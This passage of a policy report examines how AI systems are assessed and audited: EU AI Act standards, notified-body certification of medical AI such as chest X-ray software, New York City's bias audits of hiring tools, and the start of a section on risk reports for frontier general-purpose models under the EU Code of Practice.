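
The other main dispute is over who writes the technical standards. CEN and CENELEC are private associations whose standards are negotiated by experts, many of them from industry. This works well for deciding how strong a toy's plastic should be. But it is a question of justice whether a hiring tool should recommend the same share of each group or the same share of each group's qualified members, and voters and courts would expect a say in that.

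CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, and its experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. This counters the claim that industry writes the standards alone, but ANEC's participation does not show that it had as much influence as industry. EN 18286 is also a quality management standard, which raises fewer questions of rights than a standard on bias. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had called on the Commission to make the standard-setting process more transparent.

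The law limits the role of standards. The Commission decides whether to cite them, providers can choose other methods, and a court can find that a tool discriminates even if its provider followed every standard. In practice, though, a vendor that wants the presumption of conformity will follow the standard closely, and few rejected applicants will go to court.

The draft bias standard complicates the objection because it lets the provider choose a definition of fairness, as long as the provider justifies the choice in writing. This keeps a technical committee from deciding a political question for all of Europe, and it allows for differences between uses. A tool that selects people for a free training course may reasonably follow a different rule from one that selects surgeons. But it also means that two vendors can sell CE-marked ranking tools that use incompatible definitions of fairness.

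Napolitano worries that applicants will not know which idea of fairness was applied to them, because only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile. The EU database could list each tool's chosen measure and margin of error next to its declaration of conformity. A statement that a tool finds qualified men and women at rates within five percentage points of each other reveals almost nothing about how the model works, though vendors might object that publishing it would expose trade secrets. The listing would let employers compare products before buying and give researchers a specific claim to test.

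## Medical AI and assessment by outside bodies

Makers of most diagnostic software must get approval from a notified body before they can sell it in the EU, whereas vendors of hiring tools may assess their own products under the EU's AI Act. The approval requirement is older than the AI Act and covers products that hospitals already use, so medical software has the longest record of outside conformity assessment of AI. The rules are in *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021.

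### How the law classes diagnostic software

Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis. A program qualifies if it increases the contrast around a suspicious spot in an image to help a doctor decide what to do, but not if it only stores and retrieves X-rays. These examples come from *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019), which the MDCG, a group of national authorities, wrote and revised in 2025.

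The MDR sorts devices into four classes by risk. Its Rule 11 covers software:

| Class | Software in this class | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Software that no other part of the rule covers | Usually the maker |
| IIa | Software that informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment | Notified body |
| IIb | The same, if the decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention | Notified body |
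| III | The same, if the decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration | Notified body |

Since a missed lung cancer can kill, the rule could put almost any cancer-detecting software in class III, but several chest X-ray tools are in class IIb. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* lists 14 class IIb products, including Annalise Enterprise CXR, which looks for 124 findings and sorts the radiologist's queue, and CAD4TB, which looks for signs of tuberculosis. Yet according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, the official guidance gives class III to a program that controls a skin scanner and looks for melanoma.

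A device's class depends on the purpose its maker states, and the maker needs clinical evidence for every medical claim. A company that has tested its software only on collapsed lungs therefore can't advertise it for pneumonia.

### From risk file to certificate

Suppose a company develops software that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs and moves suspected cases to the top of the radiologist's queue. The company starts a risk file that lists what could go wrong, how likely and serious each harm is, and what the company has done about it.

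One risk is that the software misses a collapsed lung, so other patients move ahead and this patient waits longer than they would have without the software. Like the AI Act, the MDR puts design changes ahead of warnings, so the company might limit how long any unflagged image can wait. Another risk is that the model has learned to recognise the chest drain that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. It would then do well in tests that include many treated patients but miss untreated ones. The developers would have to test untreated patients separately and perhaps retrain the model.

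The company also has to decide how high the model's confidence score must be before the software flags an image. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung. With a low threshold, the software might find 19 of them and wrongly flag 98 other patients, so only about one flagged image in six would show a collapsed lung. With a higher threshold, it might find 17 and wrongly flag 29. The MDR does not prescribe a threshold, but the company has to argue in its file that the benefits of its choice outweigh the risks.

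For clinical evidence, the company could compare the software's results with experts' readings of images from hospitals that supplied no training data. The Danish Medicines Agency's *FAQ on AI in medical devices* adds that the development data must represent the patients the device is for, and that the maker must keep gathering evidence while the device is on the market.

The notified body then audits the company's quality system and examines the technical documentation, including the risk file and the clinical evidence. Under the European Union's consolidated text of the MDR, it examines this documentation for every class III device. For class IIa and most class IIb devices, it examines only a sample of the maker's products. A company's only product will always be in the sample, but a company with a dozen similar products might have some that no outsider has examined in detail.

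The notified body can demand more tests or refuse the certificate, as it can under the AI Act. It can also restrict the device to certain groups of patients, or require further studies after launch. A certificate lasts up to five years. During that time the notified body audits the company at least once a year, must approve significant changes to the device, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate. It can object to the company's threshold but can't design a better one, because it may not act as a consultant.

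*Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024), a 28-page questionnaire from Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, and IG-NB, its German counterpart, lists the questions that notified bodies ask about AI. A summary with the same title notes that the questionnaire sets requirements for the maker's processes but none for the product. For software that detects collapsed lungs, an assessor could ask how the company chose its threshold, but the questionnaire sets no minimum share of cases that the software must detect.

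### Refusals and waiting times

Notified bodies rarely refuse an application, and most refusals are for administrative reasons. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) surveyed all 52 notified bodies working under the MDR. By the end of February 2026, they had received 31,902 applications for devices of all kinds and refused 989 (about 3%).

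| Reason for refusal | Times recorded |
|---|---|
| Outside the notified body's remit | 156 |
| Incomplete application | 131 |
| Other | 109 |
| Product wrongly classified | 85 |
| Notified body lacked resources | 30 |
| Wrong assessment procedure | 13 |

Only the "other" group includes failures to meet the requirements, and it also includes applicants who withdrew or stopped replying. Assessment may still change designs despite the low refusal rate, because a company that gets a difficult question can redesign the product, run another test or give up, none of which counts as a refusal.

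How certification time is divided is weak evidence of which of these is common. The *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*, which summarises results from February 2025, attributes 58% of the time to makers and 42% to notified bodies. Makers may spend some of their share on redesign, but they probably spend a good deal of it supplying missing documents, because only 14 of the 52 notified bodies judged more than half of the submissions they received to be complete.

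About half of the notified bodies that had issued certificates for both a quality system and a product typically took 13 to 18 months to issue them after signing the contract, and nearly a third took 19 to 24 months. A model that was up to date when the company applied may be two years old when the first hospital installs it.

The burden also affects which products companies sell. A study by the consultancy EY for the European Commission, reported by RAPS, found that more than half of the EU's medical device companies had cut their product ranges to cope with the MDR and the parallel regulation on laboratory tests. This report counts withdrawing a product as an engineering decision. But the finding covers all medical devices, not just those that use AI, and it does not show whether companies dropped their worst products or their least profitable ones.

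### Freezing the model

The assessment puts the most pressure on the decision whether to let the model keep learning after release. The chest X-ray software could in principle learn from every correction a radiologist makes. The version in use after a year would then differ from the one in the clinical tests, and two hospitals could have different versions.

Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* explains that assessment has traditionally relied on a device giving the same result every time. In 2023, the association of Germany's notified bodies considered AI that keeps learning in use to be "in principle not certifiable" (Taylor Wessing, 2023). *Market access of continuous learning AI systems in medicine*, from the German engineering association VDE, observes that AI devices on the European and US markets have generally been static,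 meaning that their makers finished training them before release.

A company that wanted a certificate in Germany in 2023 therefore had a very strong reason to freeze its model. It is less clear how many companies would otherwise have let their models learn. Engineers have their own reasons to prefer a fixed model. They can reproduce its faults and know which version each hospital has. A self-learning model could also pick up the mistakes of the radiologists who correct it.

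Freezing the software also has a drawback. If a hospital buys a new X-ray machine that produces sharper images, the software may start to miss cases and keep missing them until the company releases an update. If the update is significant, the notified body must approve it first. About 30% of the applications in the Austrian survey were for changes to devices that already had certificates.

The United States lets makers get approval for some changes in advance. In December 2022, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explicit power to do this. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the changes the maker intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the changes' risks and benefits. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new application.

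For the collapsed-lung software, the plan might allow the company to retrain the model every six months on images from new hospitals. It might allow a release only if the new version finds at least 95% of collapsed lungs overall and at least 93% on images from portable machines. Adding a new purpose, such as detecting lung cancer, would need a new application. The tests can become less reliable if the company uses the same 500 images for every version, because its developers may gradually tune the model to those images.

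VDE outlines a European equivalent, in which a notified body would examine a change control plan as part of the first assessment. The AI Act also allows for planned changes. Under either approach, frozen models would remain the norm, since each update is a new fixed version that has to pass its tests.

### What certified products have published

Makers must give the notified body clinical evidence, but the public can't see it, so researchers have counted published papers instead. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2021) found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of 100 CE-marked radiology AI products. A follow-up with the same main title (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) repeated the count for 173 products on the market in March 2023.

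| | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Products with at least one peer-reviewed paper | 36% | 66% |
| Products with evidence on doctors' decisions, patients or costs | 18% | 31% |
| Papers independent of the vendor | 49% | 45% |
| Papers that followed patients forward in time | 19% | 16% |

The last two rows compare the 237 papers in the first review with 421 papers that the second review added, and both declines are small enough to be due to chance.

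Eighty-five products appear in both reviews, and the share of them with a published paper rose from 39% to 81%. About 36 products therefore got their first paper after they had been on the market for some time. Hospitals that bought them early had to rely on the CE mark and the vendor's claims.

The gap has not closed. Diagnostic Imaging (May 2026) reported on a review of 16 CE-marked products for lung cancer screening, six of which had no published evidence. Clinical trials are even scarcer in the US. MIT researchers found registered prospective trials for only 34 (2.5%) of the AI devices the FDA had cleared by December 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. In radiology, they found such trials for three of 1,059 devices.

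These counts show that outsiders often can't check whether a certified product helps patients, the fifth level of effect. They are weak evidence about design, because a product without a paper may have excellent evidence in its confidential file, and a published paper reports tests of the finished software, not whether a notified body's questions improved it.

Antonissen and colleagues also counted new products by year and found that the number fell from 44 in 2020 to 24 in 2021 and 4 in 2022. They attribute the fall to the MDR's stricter demands and to a saturated market that put off investors. If the MDR was a major cause, its largest effect on medical AI may have been that companies delayed products or never launched them.

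### Recalls in the United States

Recalls show which faults got past the assessors. The best recall counts come from the United States, where the FDA itself reviews devices. It clears nearly all AI devices through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The procedure doesn't require a prospective trial on people.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices. Makers had recalled 60 of them, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation.

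A later study makes that link look weaker. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled by their makers. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one. After adjusting for other differences between the groups, Ren and colleagues estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% for a typical device without a study and 3.7% for the same device with one. The plausible ranges, 1.6% to 16.8% and 1.2% to 12.7%, largely overlap.

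Recall rates differed more by type of product. Makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of stand-alone software. Companies usually sell chest X-ray tools as stand-alone software.

The causes of recalls are more informative about design. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) sorted 162 recalls by their recorded root cause, which usually comes from the maker. Software design accounted for 42%, compared with 7% of recalls for 510(k) devices in general. The fault may lie outside the AI model, though. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* attributes 75% of 113 recalls to software issues, and its examples include wrong doses of medication and scans that the system lost or sent to several patients.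 An assessor who looked only at the model's accuracy would miss faults like these.

A recall can force a design change, but only after patients have been exposed to the fault. The number of recalls also depends on how closely people monitor the devices. In the study by Lee and colleagues, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. These companies may release products too hastily, as Lee and colleagues suggest, but they may also sell more units and hear about more faults.

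### The PIP breast implants

Another weakness of Europe's system is that the maker chooses and pays its notified body. In the worst known failure, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone described in its approved documents.

The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system. Its auditors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before each visit. The auditors did not test the implants or examine the business records, which could have shown what silicone PIP was buying. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010. By then around 300,000 women in dozens of countries had received PIP implants. In 2013 a French court sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

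TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law at the time gave notified bodies no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to take all necessary steps only once they had evidence that a device might not comply.

Reform had begun in 2013, when the European Commission recommended unannounced audits and authorities from several countries started to inspect notified bodies jointly. The MDR then made the main changes binding:

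- a notified body must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product or check the production process;
- a lead auditor may not normally audit the same maker for more than three years in a row;
- a team from the Commission and other member states takes part in vetting a notified body before it can start work; and
- a maker must disclose any earlier refusal by another notified body.

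The maker still chooses and pays the notified body, and it has many to choose from. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) covers 41 notified bodies, 33 of which had issued fewer than 300 certificates under the new regulations by the end of 2025. A small notified body might hesitate to lose a large customer. But one with a queue of more than a year has little need to please customers, and it could lose its licence if it certified a dangerous product.

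The software equivalent of PIP's fraud would be to ship a different model from the one that was certified. An auditor could detect this more easily than a change of silicone, by comparing the digital fingerprint of a hospital's copy with that of the certified version. Surprise visits are less useful against a company that tests its model on five sets of images and submits only the best result. To catch that, the notified body would need its own test images, which the company had never seen.

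### Medical devices under the amended AI Act

Medical AI will have to comply with both the MDR and the AI Act. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) describes the Commission's December 2025 proposal to ease this by moving medical devices to another part of the Act. The Act's requirements would then have reached device makers only through medical device law. Industry associations lobbied for such a change, but the May 2026 agreement on the amendment left it out, according to Taylor Wessing. AI devices that a notified body must assess therefore remain high-risk, while some class I software that makers assess themselves may fall outside that category. The high-risk requirements apply to devices from 2 August 2028.

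The industry objects to the cost of complying with two laws. *AI omnibus* (2026), from the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, estimates that double assessment costs a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. This is a lobby group's upper estimate of the savings for makers of machinery, which lawmakers did exempt. Team-NB points out that the two laws provide for a single integrated procedure for medical devices. The maker still has to meet both sets of requirements.

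Team-NB is more worried about time. Its members may need a new official designation before they can assess devices under the AI Act, and it expects that process to start in early 2027 at the earliest. A notified body designated in July 2027 would have 13 months before the deadline, and certifying a product now typically takes at least that long. Makers of devices already on sale have less reason to worry, because the Act's exemption for existing systems also covers those devices, though the exemption gives makers another reason to leave an ageing model unchanged.

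## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City requires employers to have an outside auditor test certain hiring tools for bias. Unlike a notified body in Europe, which can block a medical device, the auditor can't block a tool. A bias audit tests whether a system's results differ between groups, such as sexes or ethnic groups. *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines it as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The law, which took effect in July 2023 after two delays, was the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

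An employer or employment agency that uses a covered tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must:

- have an independent auditor test the tool no more than a year before using it, and again each year;
- publish a summary of the results on its website; and
- tell candidates that it will use the tool, and what the tool assesses.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500 per violation per day. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer must offer one only if another law requires it, for example to accommodate a disability.

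The law sets no pass mark. An employer that publishes a very poor audit result has complied and can keep using the tool, although it may be breaking separate laws against discrimination.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

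*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the "four-fifths rule". The rule isn't the legal test for discrimination, and Local Law 144 doesn't mention it.

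A ratio from a small sample can easily be misleading. Even if a tool treated men and women identically and advanced 45% of each on average, chance alone would produce a gap of ten or more in this example about one time in six.

Auditors calculate the ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. They don't have to look at age, disability or pregnancy. An audit of the applicant-ranking tool would detect the penalty for career gaps only if it lowered the ratio for women as a whole, or for women of a particular racial or ethnic group.

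For tools that give scores, such as the ranking tool, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 150 men and 150 women apply, and 78 men and 72 women score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92, which is close to parity. But the recruiter reads only the top 50 CVs, and if 32 of those are from men and 18 from women, the ratio for having a CV read is 0.56. An auditor could follow the rules exactly without calculating this second ratio. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring gaps across the whole range of scores.

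### Who decides whether a tool is covered

Under DCWP's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide for themselves whether their use meets this test. Two companies could use the same ranking tool slightly differently, and only one would need an audit. The law firm Fisher Phillips advises that employers fall outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role in decisions.

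The definition affected behaviour before the law took effect. Paul White, an auditor quoted in Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* (2023), said that several of his clients put their audits aside when the final rules came out in April 2023 because they thought their recruiters were involved enough to exempt them.

That reasoning leaves out the applicants whose CVs nobody reads, as does the US personnel office's advice on federal hiring. The lawyer K.C. Halm said that an employer arguably relies on the tool alone to reject them, and another lawyer, Jey Kumarasamy, said that recruiters often don't review all of the lowest-ranked applications. If they are right, the law covers many tools whose users consider themselves exempt, but applicants can't find out how an employer weighs the scores.

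### The search for audits

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for evidence that employers were complying (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). Acting as job seekers, they spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers in case the search had missed something.

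The students found 18 audit reports (5% of employers) and 13 notices to candidates (3%). Only 11 employers published both. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or restaurants. The students also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

Outsiders can't tell whether the 95% of employers with no published audit are breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Such an employer may not use a covered tool, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, may not have heard of it, or may still be waiting for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it keeps private or has posted somewhere hard to find. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

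Null compliance is a problem for DCWP, the law's enforcer, as well as for researchers. A missing audit does not by itself prove a violation, so the agency would first have to learn how the employer makes its decisions.

### What 116 audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, about 18 months. A team of six spent hundreds of hours searching employers' careers pages and privacy policies, auditors' websites and search engines. When they found an audit on an auditor's site, they looked there for others. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the team saved permanent copies. By early November 2024 they had 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool used for one type of job.

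The researchers found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the US by revenue. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report they cite. The gap may reflect noncompliance, but some of that software only stores applications, and the law wouldn't cover it.

About 75% of the audit reports used records of real applicants, and 16% used "test data", which the rules allow when there are too few real records. The team couldn't tell which kind of data the remaining 9% used. Some auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and those scores can't show how the tool treats real people.

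Auditors may also pool records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can therefore publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data, even if its cutoff is much stricter than the others'. In the reports they posted on HireVue's tools, JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies seemed to repeat results from the same analyses without saying so.

Pooling does have one real advantage, which is size. Fleischer-Black compared the first five audits he could find:

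| Employer | Applications audited | Lowest impact ratio reported |
|---|---|---|
| NBC Universal | 4.1 million, pooled from several employers | 0.82 |
| Morgan Stanley | 263,064 | 0.90 |
| Bloomberg | 7,930 | 0.83 |
| The Hartford | 140 and 136, for two jobs | 0.33 |
| Frito-Lay | Not reported | 0.62 |

The Hartford's audit includes a warning that ratios from such small samples "may be volatile or meaningless". The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and in the Cornell study employers omitted a fifth of all ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. NBC Universal's pool was large enough to include every group. Ideally, a report would give both the pooled result and the employer's own.

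*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules let an employer exclude some historical data, such as data from a particular period, if it discloses the choice. They also let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Missing applicants

In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. In several audits, this information was missing for more than half of the applicants. The auditor must report the number of applicants with missing information but leaves them out of the ratios.

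Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. For each group, they assumed that all the missing applicants belonged to it, and that the tool had selected either none of them or all of them:

selected ÷ (applied + missing) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + missing) ÷ (applied + missing)

In the earlier example, 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men advanced. There might also be 20 applicants of unknown sex. If all 20 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 40 ÷ 120, or 33%. If all 20 were women and all advanced, it would be 60 ÷ 120, or 50%. The men's rate would stay at 50% in both cases, so the women's ratio could range from 0.67 to 1.

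Among audits that disclosed the number of missing applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

Employers could narrow the range with almost no effort, because they know how many of the missing applicants advanced. If 9 of the 20 did, the women's ratio in the example must be between 0.72 and 0.90, again with the men's rate fixed. The law doesn't require auditors to report how many of the missing applicants advanced.

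### Whether employers hide poor results

Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios in the published reports, and only nine were below 0.8. There is good reason to suspect that worse results stayed private. In a companion study by Groves and colleagues, auditors said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It may have done so because it had stopped using the tool, but it did not answer the researchers' questions.

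The incentives also discourage compliance. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, but an employer that nobody inspects is unlikely to pay it. Publishing a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination. A lawsuit could cost far more than the fine, so a company's lawyers might reasonably conclude that breaking the audit law is safer.

Secrecy can distort the public record of audit results. Suppose 100 employers have their tools audited and 50 get a poor result. If 20 of the employers with good results publish them but only 5 of those with poor results do, poor results will appear in 20% of published audits, compared with 50% of all audits.

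But some employers do publish unfavorable results. In the larger collection, 53% of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less than it seems to with the earlier count, because the 13 distinct reports in the Cornell study contained about 30 ratios each, so a small share of low ratios can be spread over many audits. All the low ratios in the larger collection came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. Employers probably do publish selectively, but that can't fully explain the published results, and nobody can estimate the extent of it without seeing the unpublished audits.

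### The comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

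Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. They work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits. The comptroller's staff did not establish that all 17 were violations. But the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so the review did not cover the much larger number that had published none.

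DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and it received few. In testimony on another bill, DCWP described its approach as "education-first". The comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's information line, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. So the low number of complaints is very weak evidence that employers were complying.

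DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to route complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and consult the city's technology office. It declined to look for possible violations beyond complaints, to research why complaints were so rare, or to investigate all the potential violations the comptroller's staff had found. Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP has the power to investigate on its own initiative but rarely used it, whereas Wright and colleagues believed the law gave it no such power.

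DCWP has since become more aggressive in general. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division, and an early focus that includes algorithmic decision-making. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. These changes give DCWP the means to enforce Local Law 144 properly, but they don't guarantee that employers that skip their audits will be penalised.

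Legislators have also responded. A city council member has introduced an AI oversight bill, and Queens Ledger's *CM Won Introduces AI Oversight Bill* cites the comptroller's findings as background. Bills in the state legislature would cover tools even when human managers play the main role in decisions, and let applicants sue vendors as well as employers.

### Whether any tool changed

Neither of the two large studies documents a vendor changing its tool after an audit. The published audits would rarely reveal such a change. Gerchick and colleagues found reports for both 2023 and 2024 in 13 cases, but without version numbers they couldn't tell whether a ratio differed because the tool had changed or only because the applicants had. Some of the later reports also seemed to reuse data from the same period as the earlier ones.

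The law also puts its duties on the employer, which usually leases the tool and can't retrain it. A vendor has a commercial reason to fix a tool that embarrasses its customers, but the published record won't show any fix made before the first audit.

The clearest change in behaviour is that some employers stopped using the tools. One told Wright and colleagues that it had done so for jobs in New York City in order to comply, although it still used them elsewhere. This counts as an engineering decision, but the employer made it to avoid the duty to audit, not because of anything an audit had found. It's also unclear whether applicants benefited. People can be biased too, as Amsterdam found when it tested its caseworkers, and no law requires New York employers to publish impact ratios for human decisions.

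Other employers may have given recruiters more say so that their tools would fall outside the law. This changes the system if recruiters now read CVs that they used to ignore, but an employer that only rewrote its description of the process has left applicants with the same system and no audit.

### The case for the law

Despite their criticisms, Wright and colleagues think the law is achieving some first steps. They think it is most likely to bring about change by making employers stop, measure their results, and discuss whether they need these tools at all. The employers that withdrew are some evidence of this. But large US employers already had to keep statistics on whom they hire, so they may not have learned much from an audit.

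The stronger defence of the law is that it created an auditing practice and a public record where there had been almost nothing. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditors, 22 vendors and 31 organisations that had posted audits, and they released all the results as an open dataset. Auditors have also begun to criticise the prescribed method in public. Those who worked for Morgan Stanley and NBC Universal wrote in their reports that they would have measured something different. Outsiders could find the random test data and the missing applicants only because employers had to publish their audits. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the equivalent test results will not be public.

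Most of the weaknesses have fairly simple remedies. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the city before using a tool, and the city to keep all audits in one public place. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any system that scores or ranks job seekers, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. Together these changes would largely end null compliance, because using a ranking tool without a registered audit would be a clear violation.

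Wright and colleagues also suggest a minimum impact ratio, which would give bad results a consequence they now lack. But with samples as small as The Hartford's, a fair tool would often fail by chance, and employers would have a new reason to choose data that would let them pass. A minimum would work better if it applied only to large samples and if the city, rather than the employer, decided which records to include.

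## Risk reports for the most capable AI models

A New York bias audit covers one tool used for one type of job, but the general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents have no single use to test. The EU's AI Act does not require conformity assessments for these models. It requires them for high-risk systems, and most systems count as high-risk because of the purpose their provider states. A general-purpose model can write code, translate contracts or rank job applicants, and it becomes part of a system only when somebody builds a product around it. A vendor that uses such a model in an applicant-ranking tool must assess the finished tool, while the model's developer has separate duties.

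The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) states that all developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. These include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that acts outside human control.

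### The Code of Practice

The Act gives little detail on how to assess a systemic risk. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) provides it. Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers may comply with the Act in another way. The European Commission says its enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code. Meta refused to sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", ITPro reported.

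A developer that signs must first write a framework that divides each main risk into tiers defined by measurable capabilities. At least one tier must describe capabilities the model does not yet have. The developer then tests the model and may go ahead if it decides the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, or restrict or withhold the model.

The decision must include a safety margin, because tests can underestimate what a model can do. Suppose a developer's framework requires stronger safeguards once a model completes 50% of a set of hacking tasks. If earlier tests underestimated models by up to ten percentage points, the developer should apply those safeguards at 40%.

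Under the Code, the decision therefore depends on what the assessment finds, whereas the US rule for federal agencies mainly penalizes them for not doing an assessment. But the developer defines what counts as acceptable.

### What a model report contains

Before releasing a model, the developer sends the Commission's AI Office a "Safety and Security Model Report". The main contents are:

| Part | What the developer reports |
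|---|---|
| Description | How it built the model, what the model can do, how people will use it and how it should behave |
| Reasons for proceeding | Why the risks are acceptable, what would make that conclusion invalid, and how the developer reached its decision |
| Test results | How it ran and scored each relevant test, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs |
| Safeguards | Measures against misuse and theft, and the limits of the measures against misuse |
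| Outside reports | Any available reports from independent evaluators, or a justification for not using one |
| Outlook | How it plans to develop the model over the next six months, and what new safeguards it will add |

The random samples make it harder for a developer to show only flattering examples, and the AI Office can ask for more samples. It is also valuable for the developer to state what would make its conclusion invalid. For example, a developer might write that its argument holds only while the model can't complete a certain kind of attack without human help. If a later test shows that the model can, the developer must update the report.

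The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except any that national security law requires. The public gets at most a summary, without commercially sensitive details. The developer must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed.

The Code does not require a developer to wait for the AI Office to approve the report. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full version up to 15 business days late if it immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. In this respect, the report is closer to internal control than to the certificate a notified body issues for medical software.

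### What the Commission can enforce

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply. According to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the AI Office can now:

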